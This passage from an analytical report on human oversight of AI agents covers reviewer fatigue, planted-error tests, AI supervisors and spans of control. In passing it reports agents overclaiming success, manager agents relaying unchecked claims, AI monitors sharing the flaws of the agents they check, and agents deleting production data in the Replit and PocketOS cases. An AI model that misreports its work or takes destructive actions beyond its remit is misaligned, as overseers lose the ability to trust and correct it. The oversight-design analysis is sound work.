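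An agent with plenty of other work can reasonably ask early, because the person can answer while the agent continues. The agent can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. But the best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting, so no method that scores each one separately, for instance by urgency, always gives that order.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method lowered a combined measure of delays, searches, interruptions and answering time by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. Because the measure combines all four, the person's workload did not necessarily fall by as much.

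The model assumes that the system has an accurate probability of success for each search and that the person always answers correctly, but Waymo's assistant in Austin got even a simple yes-or-no question wrong. It also leaves out the review of finished work. In the first example above, answering requests takes 2 of the 20 minutes, so eliminating every question would raise the ceiling only from 3 tasks an hour to 3.3. Better ordering would help most with agents that ask many questions and whose work is quick to check.

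### Limits on reviewers and planted errors

A person can always exceed the ceiling by reviewing less carefully. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations cap each reviewer's load over a fixed period, with the cap depending on the risk of the work. If the load exceeds the cap, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The recommendation includes no figure for the cap, so each organisation would have to find its own.

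In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens without such a limit. An automatic filter scored the risk of 125 actions by coding agents and sent the riskiest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of actions. After that, the chance of a correct judgment fell by two percentage points with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Actions reviewed before fatigue | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed at the best share | Dangerous actions missed when the reviewer sees everything |
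|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds, because reviewing harmless actions used up the attention needed for dangerous ones. This result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured, so the percentages don't show where to set a real limit. The pattern is still plausible, because Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

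An organisation could look for its own limit by planting errors in the work and recording how many its reviewers catch at different loads. If they catch 18 of 20 errors at three changes an hour but only 11 of 20 at six, then six an hour is probably too fast. Reid and colleagues also suggest reusing past cases. Experts first establish the right answer with as much time as they need, and the organisation then compares it with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

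Other signs of overload are easier to monitor. Reid and colleagues list the age of the oldest waiting request, the number of approvals per hour and how often reviewers overrule the agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't take longer when the work becomes more complex. None of these signs is conclusive, since a reviewer may also become faster through practice. Planted errors are therefore especially valuable, because they test whether the reviewer still notices faults.

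The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test. Somebody also has to remove them before the code reaches customers. Planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of failure the organisation already knows about.

A developer working alone will find most of this hard to apply, because nobody else can plant the errors or take over when the queue grows. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend a reviewer who does not benefit from approving the work, but a solo developer has to review the work while wanting the feature finished.

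These measures don't raise the 60 / h ceiling, and planted errors lower it slightly because reviewing them takes time. They help an organisation notice when people have stopped reviewing properly and only seem to be managing more agents.

### AI agents that supervise other agents

Other agents can take over some of the reviewing. In the first example, the person spends 12 minutes on each review and misses a failure in one task out of 20. Suppose an AI supervisor cuts the person's review to 2 minutes, but a failure now gets through in one task out of 10. If each missed failure still takes an hour to repair, h falls from 20 to 13 minutes and the ceiling rises from 3 tasks an hour to 4.6.

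The benefit disappears if missed failures take too long to repair. At 200 minutes per repair, h is 27 minutes with or without the AI supervisor. Above that, the AI supervisor uses more human time than it saves. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show why the same AI reviewer might be a good choice for internal tools and a poor one for a billing system.

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) presents an economic model of AI supervision. The system's designer chooses how many agents to use and how to reward them, but can't directly see what each agent does. A supervising agent can monitor them at a cost, and its information becomes more accurate as it spends more.

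In this model, when conditions change, for instance because the agents' results become less predictable, it is best to change the size of the team and leave the rewards as they are. It is also best to pair the best supervisors with the best workers. This is an argument against saving money by having a cheap AI model check an expensive one, at least where the supervisor's skill affects how much it finds.

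In Ray's model, the supervisor has its own interests, so the designer has to reward it for the effort of monitoring. Supervision can improve the workers' incentives, but it adds the problem of motivating the supervisor. A similar problem could arise in training if a grader rewarded an AI reviewer for a convincing verdict without checking whether it had read the work.

Ray's results are hard to apply directly to coding agents. The model treats all agents in a team as identical and assumes that they respond to rewards much as paid workers would, but developers don't negotiate pay with coding agents. The model also leaves out the time a person needs to check the supervisor, so we can't use it to calculate how many agents one person could oversee.

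A more practical weakness is that supervisors may make the same mistakes as the agents they check. Suppose that 100 tasks include ten false successes, and that two AI reviewers each miss 20% of false successes on average. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 4%, so an average of 0.4 false successes get through. If they always miss the same ones, an average of two get through, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges can share errors with the system they assess or be too ready to agree with it. In the Bun rewrite, two reviewing agents both passed a placeholder that should have been replaced.

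A manager agent can also pass on claims it hasn't checked, which may be why agents in OverclaimBench rarely admitted a gap when they had to use subagents. A person who reads only the manager agent's summary can't tell whether it is based on a test result or on another agent's claim. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on the legal control of agents, adds that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't itself prevent them, and that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor.

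A supervising agent could receive the files, test results and action logs instead of the worker's summary, and a separate program could compare the supervisor's account with those logs. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving agents some impossible tasks, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. An agent that returns a summary fails the test. Using a different model as supervisor may reduce shared errors, though different models can still have similar weaknesses.

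Even so, AI supervision is least dependable on the tasks where people most need it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human oversight is hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to do and hard to verify. Those tasks may be nearly as hard for an AI reviewer to verify. An AI reviewer is a better choice for work where it can find concrete evidence, such as a failing test or a line that differs from the original.

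### The cases compared

The vehicle fleets and agent projects differ in much more than the number of units per person.

| Case | How a need for attention appears | Time per intervention | Who detects silent failures | Safe stop | Span observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing drones, simulated | Pilot notices aircraft or weather | Not reported; one pause covers the fleet | Not tested | Fly home or land | 76 on average, 96 at most |
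| Waymo robotaxis | Car sends a question | Seconds | Police, bus cameras, Waymo's monitoring | Pull over or stay stopped | About 17 moving cars per assistant, estimated |
| Agents reviewing files | Final report, which may be false | Not measured | Someone who compares the report with the log | Finished report can wait | Not measured |
| Claude Code permission prompts | Prompt before an action | Seconds, often without reading | User or classifier, if either notices | Agent waits at the prompt | Not measured |
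| Firm that doubled its code output | Pull request awaiting review | Not measured | Reviewers, tests, later users | Unmerged code can wait | Not measured |
| ParallelPilot experiment | Card blinks or turns green | Not measured | Nobody had to review the code | Idle agent waits | 3.25 at the peak, on average |
| Developers' own accounts | Question or finished session | Up to about 30 minutes for a review | Developer, colleagues, tests | Finished work can wait | 2 to about 12 |
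| Bun rewrite and Fermat proof | Failing check or a fault in the process | Not measured; one instruction can cover many agents | Compiler, tests or proof checker | Unmerged code or unfinished proof can wait | 64 for Bun, dozens for the proof |
| Replit and PocketOS deletions | No warning before the damage | PocketOS had nine seconds | Customer, afterwards | None once the deletion had begun | 1 |

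The largest spans come from settings where individual units seldom need a person. Wing's pilots watched the airspace and weather, and Sumner adjusted a few processes while software checked most of the agents' work. The smaller spans come mostly from developers who had to understand separate tasks. Each deletion involved only one agent, so a small span does not prevent damage if that agent can reach something valuable.

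Many entries for time per intervention are missing, so fan-out cannot be calculated for most cases. Researchers have measured the number of agents per person far more often than the time a person spends on each one. The last column also mixes very different quantities, such as the number of cars that share a pool of assistants and the number of open sessions that are only waiting for review.

The number of machines one person can supervise varies with the mission, even when the machines are similar. The Oregon State research group that includes Adams and Sanchez, who led the Wing trials, has also tested pilots in more demanding work, such as fighting wildfires with drones. The university's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots could supervise four aircraft in complex situations. Four was not necessarily the maximum, but it is far fewer than the 76 in Wing's trials. A change of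 mission can matter more than any difference between drones and software agents.

### Why five to nine is not a safe default

A familiar rule of thumb in management gives each manager five to nine subordinates. Applied to agents, it would suit some by coincidence and badly overload the supervisor of others. In the formula, a span of five to nine means that each agent runs alone for four to eight times as long as it needs a person. If each task takes 20 minutes of human time, the agents would have to run alone for 80 to 160 minutes. If each takes 7 minutes, 28 to 56 minutes would be enough.

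The rule also relies on what people do for their managers. An experienced employee remembers last month's decisions, usually knows which problems to raise and can be held responsible for careless work, so the manager doesn't have to inspect everything. Subordinates can help each other without involving the manager. Agents can check each other's work, but they may share the same faults, and the person who started them remains responsible.

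An agent's abilities can also change faster than an employee's. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent that keeps memories between sessions changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. They also warn that delegation between agents leaves the supervisor less time to step in and adds to their workload. A span of control measured with four independent agents may therefore be too large once those agents start delegating to others.

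A developer could get a more useful number by timing a week of ordinary work, including time spent writing instructions, answering questions, reviewing, and repairing earlier mistakes. Leaving out the repairs would make careless review look efficient. Dividing the total time by the number of accepted tasks gives h. It's best to do this separately for each kind of work, since an average of quick chores and difficult design changes would describe neither. The developer can then calculate a span for each kind, reduce it by 30% to leave room for problems that occur at the same time, and measure again after changing models or giving the agents new tools.
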